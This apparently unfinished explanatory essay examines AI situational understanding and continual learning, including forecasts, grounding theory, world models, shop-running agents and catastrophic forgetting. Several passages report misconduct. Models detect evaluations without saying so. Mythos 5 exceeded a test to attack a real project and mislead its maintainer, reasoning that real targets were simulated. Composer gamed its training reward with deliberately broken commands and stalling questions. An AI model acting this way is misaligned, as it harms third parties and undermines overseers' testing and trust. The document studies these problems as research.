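# Forecasting AI Systems That Understand Their Situation and Keep Learning

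## Models that stop learning when they are released

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, does nearly all of its learning before its developer releases it. Millions of people may use it every day, but what it has stored stays the same until the developer trains an update or a successor. Much of its knowledge comes from text that people wrote, and comparatively little from acting in the world and observing the result. Researchers have tried for decades to build systems that keep learning while in use. Forecasters now try to estimate when such systems will arrive at full scale, and whether they will also better understand the circumstances they work in.

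### From training to release

A language model contains a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights, according to the Transformer article *Teaching AI to learn*. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. What the model has learned is stored in their final values, not in a separate list of facts that an engineer could open and correct.

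Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After trillions of words, the network can write, translate and program. It has information about events only up to roughly the date the collection ends, called the training cutoff.

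In post-training, the next stage, people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The developer also gives the model problems that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reinforces whatever led to correct solutions. The developer and outside groups then test the model before release. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the outside testers of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, included the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities.

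Then deployment begins, the period when the model is in use, whether inside the developer's company or by the public. Its weights no longer change, which makes it a fixed model. Transformer points out that if a user tells the model it did a good job, this has no effect on the weights. At present that protects the model. If it changed with every piece of feedback, hostile users could easily push it towards racist replies, and even well-meaning users would probably wear away its earlier training.

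### A day in an office

Suppose a wholesale firm uses this model in its accounts office. On Monday an employee opens a session, uploads a batch of supplier invoices and asks the model to match them against the firm's orders. The instructions, the invoices and the model's earlier replies are all in the context window, which is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, had a context window of about 2 million tokens, roughly the length of 25 novels.

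The firm runs the model as an agent, meaning in a loop with tools. The model produces a request, such as to open a file or search a mailbox. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model produces its next step based on that result. The loop repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it.

Around ten o'clock the agent books a credit note as an invoice, because the supplier uses one form for both and marks credits only with a small "C" after the number. The employee explains this, and for the rest of the day the agent books this supplier's credit notes correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. The explanation is in the context window and changes what the model does, but not its weights. The effect can be considerable. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) tried writing essays with a model and found its first suggestions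 bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, it could produce good suggestions for the next one.

The employee closes the session on Monday evening. Tuesday's session starts with the same weights and an empty context window, so the agent again books the next credit note as an invoice.

Firms partly remedy this by having the software save notes and load them into later sessions. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin. A note is enough for the letter "C", but notes work less well for knowledge that is hard to put into words, or whose importance was not clear when the summary was written. Patel describes a programming agent that condensed a long session into a short summary and then undid an improvement he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for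 it. A person who had spent six months in the accounts office would have learned many such reasons and written down few of them.

Businesses commonly complain that they have to guide their models again and again. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes companies doing this "as though they were new employees". The article profiles a start-up that sells a remedy, so its diagnosis calls for some caution. It also cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, of whom 80% said AI had made them personally more productive but only 37% saw any contribution to their organisation's earnings. Forgetting between sessions may partly explain that gap, but so may slow reorganisation or cost, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributes.

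### Two abilities, missing or partial

A system has grounded situational understanding when it accurately understands its own particular circumstances, can update that understanding, and bases it on perception, action and feedback as well as on descriptions. Continual learning means persistent updates during deployment. It is effective when the updates are frequent and efficient and leave earlier abilities intact.

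The agent in the accounts office has a little of both. It can read the firm's files and see what its own requests return, but it has never watched a delivery come in and can check documents only against other documents. The same difficulty is easier to see in robots. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) notes that a robot that has practised for millions of steps can still meet something new when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. Saved notes are a weak form of persistent update, and stronger forms exist in the laboratory. In October 2026, Google researchers described a "sleep" phase in which a model moves what it picked up in use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method as published research that is not yet part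 of a product.

Current models are capable despite these limits. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. METR tracks the time horizon of leading models, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. In its original results this length doubled every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*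 (2026). One Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, windows and login screen. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the same model scored 64.9%, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, and outperformed most systems built specially to control robots. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* recounts how an entrepreneurship professor asked the model for a business that would earn $20,000 a year. The model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and returned a plan that would have been impressive from a team of MBA students.

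Models do less well at whole jobs, which is one reason forecasters single out these two abilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to its users. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

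Forecasters disagree about what causes these shortfalls. Patel attributes them mostly to the inability to learn on the job, while others expect larger and better-trained fixed models to close much of the gap. The failures are consistent with either view. An agent may fail at a four-hour task because it lacks six months of experience in that office, or because it is poor at the task. If lack of experience is the reason in most jobs, when AI can do them would depend largely on when continual learning arrives.

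The other reason is safety. When a developer tests a fixed model and then releases it, the released model has the same weights as the one tested. It may still behave differently, because behaviour also depends on what is in the context window, and testers can't try every possible context. If a system keeps learning after release, its weights may differ from the tested ones too. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi observed that machine learning students are taught early on never to mix training with testing. Models that learn during deployment do mix them, and Choi worries that earlier safety tests may then no longer be valid.

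### How forecasters state a date

Nobody knows when a learning system, meaning an AI system capable of effective continual learning, will arrive. Careful forecasters therefore give a probability distribution over dates, with a chance for each year and some probability left for the distant future and for never. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival. In June 2025, Patel gave 2032 as his median for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that his own median was the end of 2028.

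Two forecasters can share a median and still disagree sharply about how much to prepare for earlier years. If both name 2032, one might put the chance at 10% by 2028 and 90% by 2036, while the other puts it at 30% by 2028 and only 60% by 2040. Patel's expectations for artificial general intelligence (AGI) lean towards the second pattern. The computing power used for training has grown more than fourfold a year, which he thinks cannot continue past 2030, so he expects the yearly chance of AGI to be high this decade and to drop afterwards. He also considers a dangerous superintelligence in 2028 plausible enough to justify preparing for it now, even though his median for learning on the job is well after 2028.

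Many forecasts are conditional: if X, then Y by 2030. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human researchers and have no AI. Anyone who thinks a slowdown possible has to do some arithmetic before using the forecast. Take, purely for illustration, a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 without a slowdown, a 10% chance with one, and a 30% chance that a slowdown happens:

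$$P(\text{2027}) = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

A reader can accept the conditional forecast and still think an intelligence explosion in 2027 is less likely than not. The condition is easy to forget, and the post's full title omits it while announcing the explosion for 2027.

A forecast's date also depends on which event it refers to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the time until an AI system has a given capability from the time until it affects the physical world, and from later points such as when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that *can* automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The chance that such AI will actually be doing most of this work by then would have to be a good deal lower, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. In remarks from November 2026 that Zvi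 quotes in *AI #193*, one commentator put adoption among the 500 largest American companies at only about half, and an OpenAI employee still came across firms among the top 100 that used no programming agents. The lag can be far shorter inside an AI company, where researchers can use a model before outsiders have access to it.

Of the forecasts above, only the exchange between Patel and Kokotajlo is directly about continual learning. The others are about what an AI system can produce, and they leave open whether producing it would require the system to learn on the job or to understand its own situation better than the agent in the accounts office does.

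Three questions matter most to people who have to plan around such systems. Will AI systems acquire these two abilities, and if so, when? How much of today's thinking about the risks, which largely assumes a fixed model, would have to change if they did? What should developers, researchers and governments do while the timing is unknown?

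## What it means to understand one's situation

Understanding one's situation has no standard definition. People who build robots, study language or test AI systems for safety mean different things by it, and a system can do well by one group's measure and badly by another's. Grounded situational understanding combines three older ideas: grounding, which is the link between words and the things they refer to; a world model, which predicts what will follow from events and actions; and situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge about itself. Distinguishing them is useful because current systems are much stronger in some than in others.

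### Words and the things they refer to

Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a dictionary written in Chinese would find each unknown sign explained by other unknown signs, and would never connect the sign for "horse" to an actual horse. Harnad (1990) used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* to ask how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, rather than only to the people who read its output. In his view, more text would not help the learner, even if it included all of Chinese literature.

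In Harnad's solution, a system first needs internal copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then has to learn, from examples and feedback, which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to those features. He thought neural networks were suited to this. Once some names are grounded this way, the system can learn others from descriptions. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could pick out a zebra at first sight. Harnad's practical test of grounding is whether a system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. In a footnote, he allowed that if symbols alone gave AI all the performance its builders wanted, nobody would have reason to demand more.

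Thirty years later Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend by them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A program that learns only to predict strings of text is given expressions from $E$ but never intents from $I$, so on this view it has nothing from which to learn the relation between them.

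The 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands, each with one stranded English speaker. The octopus is brilliant at statistics but has never seen either island. In time it predicts one islander's replies so well that it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it can only send back the sort of praise that followed similar messages. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what sticks are.

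### Predicting what follows

A system that can name everything on a dinner table may still be unable to predict what happens if somebody pulls the cloth. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design centred on this kind of prediction in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its world model takes an estimate of the present state and a possible action, and predicts the next state. Another component tries out sequences of actions inside the world model, a third scores the predicted results, and the system carries out the best sequence. LeCun wants the predictions to be abstract summaries that leave out irrelevant detail, just as a driver needs to predict where the car in front is heading but not how each leaf beside the road will move.

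A network may also develop a world model that nobody designed. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) describes a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being shown a board or the rules. The researchers then trained small programs, called probes, to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and the best probes got fewer than 2% of squares wrong. When the researchers altered that activity to match a different position, the network's next moves changed to suit the new board. This second result matters more because it showed that the network used the information and that the probes had not merely found a pattern of their own.

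Good predictions do not guarantee a good world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. The networks proposed legal turns almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by these answers, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them running over the top of others. When the researchers forced detours at a rate of only 1%, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. Networks trained on random wandering, which covers more unusual turns, had more accurate maps than those trained only on efficient routes. These were small networks from 2024, so the numbers are of historical interest, but researchers can still use the method of changing the conditions slightly and checking whether a model still performs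 well.

Richens and colleagues, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), came at the question from theory. They proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of many-step goals must contain a predictive model of its surroundings, and that an outsider can extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the agent "thinks" it is that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The observer offers it two goals. Both involve trying the action many times, but one counts as reached if $s'$ comes up at most $k$ times, and the other if it comes up more often than that. A competent agent picks the goal with better odds. The observer raises $k$ step by step, and the point at which the agent switches reveals its estimate $\hat{P}$ of the true probability $P$. The error has a limit:

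$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

$n$ is the length of the goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is the largest proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, the goals are 101 steps long, and the shortfall is at most 10%, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the true probability.

This fits the taxi result. A network that is good only at familiar routes does not need an accurate map, and Richens and colleagues show that an agent that considers only its next step needs no world model. Their proof assumes that the environment is fully observable and its rules are fixed. An accounts office meets neither condition, so the theorem gives a reason to expect world models in capable agents but does not establish how good those models are in practice.

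Video and robots offer a more direct test. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model in the spirit of LeCun's proposal. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to learn the effects of a robot's actions. In laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings, robot arms using the model to plan picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts. At the same time, Meta published a test that uses pairs of similar clips, one of which breaks a law of physics. Video models scored at or near chance on it, while people made almost no mistakes. Robot control has improved since, and Fable 5.2, a general model, made a large gain with a simulated two-armed robot. But a gain like that could come either from predicting consequences or from having learned many movements that usually work.

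### Knowledge about oneself

Situational awareness, as AI safety researchers use the term, needs no body and hardly any perception. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) measured it with more than 13,000 questions in seven task categories. The tasks included recognising one's own writing, predicting one's own behaviour, telling a test from real use, and following an instruction that makes sense only to a reader who knows it is an AI. All 16 models did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models post-trained as assistants beat versions that had only been pretrained, although they did no better on general knowledge. That suggests developers partly teach this kind of knowledge by telling the model what it is, so a system can acquire it from descriptions. Harnad thought the meaning of "horse" could not be acquired that way.

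Evaluators worry that a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues mixed 1,000 records from tests and from real use and asked models to sort them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83 and people 0.92. Models that suspect a test do not always mention it in their written reasoning. Failure First, analyzing Anthropic's own safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview (introduced in April 2026), put the model's unstated awareness of being tested at about 29%.

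### Three hard cases

A model that has learned only from text might be able to list what belongs in kitchen drawers and correctly predict that milk left on a high flame will boil over. It may have a fair world model of kitchens in general, but it is not in one, and nothing corrects it when it is wrong about a particular cook's stove. If the cook keeps it informed, it has a specific situation to reason about, but its knowledge of that situation is secondhand and only as accurate as the cook's reports.

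A warehouse robot might have a grounded understanding of the shelf but no understanding of its own situation. It finds the right box, allows for the weight and adjusts its grip when the box slips, but it has no information that engineers are testing it that day. This hardly matters for lifting boxes, but it would matter a great deal if the robot's instructions differed between tests and normal work. The importance of the gap therefore depends on which facts are relevant to the task, and a single grade for "understanding" would hide this.

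The last case, an agent that knows a shop only through messages, has been tried more than once. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, answered customers in the office chat and asked people from Andon Labs to fill the shelves. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

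Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would bear the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept that price even after a customer pointed this out. When an employee asked why it gave a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius conceded the point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. In each case it had the relevant fact, and even a rough model of how buyers behave would have been enough to use it.

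Claudius also became confused about what it was. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then wrote that it had signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after it recorded in its notes a meeting with that team that never happened. Its instructions had described it as a digital agent from the start. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, and concedes that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, the wholesaler was secretly Andon Labs, and an agent that gets all its information from messages has few ways to discover such a deception.

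*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites the shop's failure to make a profit as evidence that AI systems struggle in complex surroundings. But by December, when Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase, the shop rarely had a losing week and had machines in three cities. Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, now used newer models, could always see what it had paid for an item, and had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic made these changes together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better understanding. The compulsory checks were among the most effective changes, and a checklist works partly by reducing how much its user needs to understand. Claudius was also still easy to fool. One employee persuaded it, without proof, that a whole department had voted on a name for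 the shop's AI chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had won the actual job.

Andon Labs has since moved on to full-sized premises. In April 2026 it gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna handled the design, stock and hiring but failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). People still do the physical work in these businesses (Fortune, 2026), and Andon Labs' staff helped with the lease and permits. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months a little over $60,000 remained and the shop had taken in about $20,000. Luna had priced a book that normally costs $25 at $48. A new shop might lose money under a human manager too, especially with a lease that Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I.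 Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts at $7,500 a month. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm did better at first, to judge by PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but that article appeared only about two weeks after the agent took over, when curiosity alone could explain the customers.

Luna's most telling mistake involved a rule it had written itself. Its staff handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna did nothing for weeks because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The employee was dismissed only after the company reminded Luna. Luna could see the rota and the late arrivals, but it no longer remembered the rule that made them significant, so better sensors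 would not have prevented the mistake.

### Having information and being guided by it

Unlike Luna, which had lost its information, the model in a more serious case had the information in plain words, but this made no difference to what it did. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests under permissive conditions to learn what a model could do if someone misused it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it tried to compromise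 a real software project and mislead the person who maintained it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

In August AISI was not yet sure whether the model had the information that its target was real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Its researchers then rebuilt the scenario as a simulation. They gave the model a standard summary of its actions up to that point, and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently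 attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

The most charitable explanation is that the model did not believe the summary. The replays were simulations, and a test can contain anything its writer chooses, so a model that thought the maintainer was invented would have been right. In the original run it would have been wrong, and the model's reasoning makes this explanation harder to accept. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The Indian Express adds that it never made the opposite error of wrongly arguing that a target was real. Simple confusion should produce some errors of both kinds. AISI describes the pattern as motivated reasoning, in which the model's steps favour whatever conclusion lets the task continue. Anthropic had reached a similar view in September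 after reviewing several other incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

The model may also have recalled the information about harm when asked about it directly, but not during a long technical task that kept its focus on the goal. Or it may have considered the information during the task but given it too little weight. The experiments do not fully separate these explanations, and the remedies would differ. A model that disbelieves true reports needs better evidence about its surroundings, whereas better aims are needed if it believes the reports and continues anyway.

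Other models behaved this way less often. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the original run from one point in its record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several developers.

This is a reason to define situational understanding partly by how a system uses what it knows. A system understands its circumstances only to the extent that the relevant facts shape what it predicts and plans, even when nobody asks about them. The burglar shows that a system can understand its situation and still have bad aims, so bad conduct does not prove a lack of understanding. Passing a questionnaire is not enough to prove understanding, since Mythos 5 would have passed one.

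### How far text can go

*To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute about text to a blog post and a sprawling Twitter argument in 2018, well before the octopus thought experiment. Part of Bender and Koller's case is true by definition, since a learner that sees only expressions never observes the intents behind them. They also predict that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. As a demonstration, they prompted GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the message about the bear and the sticks, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

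The prediction has proved a poor guide to what AI systems can do, since any leading model now gives sensible advice about bears. Text contains a great deal of the world's structure because people who could see wrote it. Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), found that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model that had learned from text. Bender and Koller could answer that an accurate internal map still has to be connected to the real world at some point. They could also answer that today's successes do not refute them, because developers now also train models on images, on the results of running programs and on people's ratings. Both points are fair, but the second also means that their argument no longer describes the leading systems. Harnad's zebra example fits those systems better,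 because in it a limited number of words are grounded in perception and a very large number of descriptions are built from them.

A system cannot learn the current state of a particular place from text written beforehand. Someone or something has to observe the place, and the system has to take in the result, remember it and act on it. The best current models are strong on general knowledge and facts about themselves, and they can perceive a good deal through images, cameras and the output of their tools. They are least dependable at remembering the particular facts of a situation and using them to decide what to do next. For example, Luna had access to the shop's security cameras, orders and accounts. Moneywise reports that in a telephone interview with NBC, it explained why a certain brand of tea suited the shop. Minutes later it wrote in an email, "We do not sell tea. I don't know why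 I said that."

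## What it means to keep learning

Luna, the shop agent, lost a rule from its own staff handbook because it had no dependable way to carry lessons from one week to the next. Continual learning would give it one. The word "continual" is useful because most AI products now stop learning on release. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), still finds it odd. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he argues that before the present AI boom it would have made no sense to talk about learning that wasn't continual.

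### The definition and its neighbours

Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026) define continual learning as persistent updates during deployment, in the essay series that includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*. Whether an agent meets this definition is more or less a yes-or-no question, but an agent that meets it can still learn poorly. The three measures of effectiveness are matters of degree: how frequent the updates are, how efficiently the agent learns from them, and how well it avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

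*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, puts much the same idea into a formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for everything the system stores outside them, such as notes, and $e$ for new experience. $U$ is the procedure that turns experience into a change. In an agent built on a fixed model, only $s$ changes.

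Researchers disagree about whether a change in $s$ alone counts as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* reserves the term for changes to the weights, arguing that a chatbot that recalls a user's name is only looking it up. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, includes memory features and even in-context learning. The broad definition suits forecasting better, because an employer mostly cares whether Friday's work reflects what happened on Monday, wherever the system stores what it learned. The narrow definition does mark a real technical boundary, since changing the weights is the part that researchers find hard.

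In-context learning on its own usually fails the persistence condition, though this is partly a matter of degree. If a model could keep one session going throughout a six-month project, what it learned would last as long as anyone needed it. Stored notes persist, so they count, but an agent that writes useless notes does not learn effectively.

Retraining a model every few months also differs from continual learning. The developer makes a lasting change, but does so outside deployment, on material it has selected, and tests the new version before anyone uses it. By contrast, the Oxford page describes an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The distinction becomes less clear as the time between versions shrinks, and at least one company has already cut that time to a few hours.

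### A notebook and an instruction file

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, the condition of the hero of *Memento*. Many people with this condition manage with diaries and whiteboards. The paper says that such a patient learns nothing internally, yet recovers enough after each lapse to function. Whether this counts as continual learning under the definition above depends on what we include in the system, since the patient alone hardly qualifies but the patient together with the notebook does. The comparison is a little generous to the models, because some patients still get better at manual skills through practice, without remembering that they practised, and a fixed model has nothing equivalent.

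An agent can also keep learning by writing instructions for itself. Programming agents such as Claude Code read a text file at the start of a session and can add to it as they work. If the agent in the accounts office wrote down what the letter "C" means and loaded the file the next morning, it would be a continual learner. It would do well on two of the three measures of effectiveness. It would learn very efficiently, since one correction is enough, and the new lesson couldn't damage what the model already knew, since the weights never change.

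The file has the usual weaknesses of notes, and the agent must also find and apply the right note weeks later, which Luna failed to do. If an employee writes the file instead, the update persists just as well, but the employee is doing the learning, and their time limits the agent's progress. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives a more hopeful view of such methods. It points out that newer models use their memories more successfully, and that writing a memory is essentially the same task as summarising a long session when the context window fills up, which the leading developers already train their models to do.

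### Where an update can live

Several parts of a language-model agent can change after release. One is the memory bank, a store outside the model from which the software loads material when it seems relevant. The file in the accounts office is an example. In more elaborate versions, nobody has to choose what to store. Mem0, for example, extracts facts from each step of a conversation and later retrieves those closest in meaning to the current problem.

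The context window can also hold the lesson directly. The simplest method is to keep the whole record of earlier tasks there for the model to draw on. When the record gets too long, products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex condense it automatically and continue from the summary.

An agent can also gain new tools. *ContinualSkillBench* (August 2026) tests agents on 500 tasks arranged in five streams and gives them a repository of "skills", which are reusable instructions for a kind of task and can include working code. After each task, the agent receives feedback and may write a new skill or revise an old one. The researchers compare its results with those it gets when it does every task from scratch. If a saved skill includes a script that converts one supplier's invoices into the firm's format, the agent has in effect built itself a tool.

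Updates can also change the program that surrounds the model and decides when to plan, when to call a tool and when to check the result. SICA, a 2025 research agent, edited its own program after seeing its test scores, and went from solving 17% of a set of real programming problems to 53%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another 2025 system, also rewrote its own code.

A system can also keep learning through changes to its weights. The clearest case in a product is Composer, the programming model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the model's training cycle, which Cursor made public in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if nothing has become significantly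 worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

The gains were modest. Between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Training on live use also rewarded some unwanted behaviour. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so training favoured deliberately broken commands on tasks the model would probably fail, because these carried no penalty. Later the model began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the drop in editing and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when training on real users than in a simulation. This seems right where users can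 see the trick, as with a broken command, but less obviously right where they can't.

By this definition, Composer is almost the reverse of the instruction file. A single sentence is enough to update the file, but the file can hold only what can be put into words. Composer's updates are frequent and change the model's weights, but they are inefficient. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that progress requires large batches, so one user's explanation about one project has almost no effect.

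### Catastrophic forgetting

A network stores its knowledge across shared weights, so a change made for one purpose affects others. In 1989, researchers described how a network trained on one task and then on another could abruptly lose its ability to do the first. A model with only two weights can show why.

Suppose the model takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and answers with

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

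Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with the right answer 2. The weights start at zero, and training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so both rise equally until they reach $w = (1, 1)$. The model now answers $1 + 1 = 2$.

Task B also has one example. For the input (1, 0), the right output is 3, but the model outputs 1. Because the second input is zero, training changes only $w_1$, which goes up until the weights are (3, 1) and the model gets task B right. But on task A the model now outputs $3 + 1 = 4$, twice the right value, because nothing in the second round of training preserved its performance on that task.

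Yet the model had room for both. With the weights at (3, −1), it answers 2 on task A and 3 on task B. A training method could have found this solution by moving only in the direction (1, −1), which raises one weight by exactly as much as it lowers the other. Starting from (1, 1), a step of size $t$ gives

$$w = (1+t,\; 1-t)$$

and the answer to task A is $(1+t)+(1-t) = 2$ whatever $t$ is. At $t = 2$ the model solves task B as well. Forgetting here was a fault of the method, and the network had the capacity to avoid it. That isn't always so. If a third task required the answer 1 for the input (0, 1), then $w_2$ would have to be 1, and no pair of weights could satisfy all three tasks. A model with a trillion weights has far more room, but it also has far more to preserve, and nobody can list the millions of things it has learned in order to work out which directions are safe.

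How much forgetting matters depends on whether the lost information becomes relevant again. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as the highest average reward over an unlimited future, given limited computing power. Under this definition, a system need not remember everything, and losing information that never becomes relevant again is not catastrophic. For example, the weights (3, 1) are good if task A never recurs.

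### Remedies and their costs

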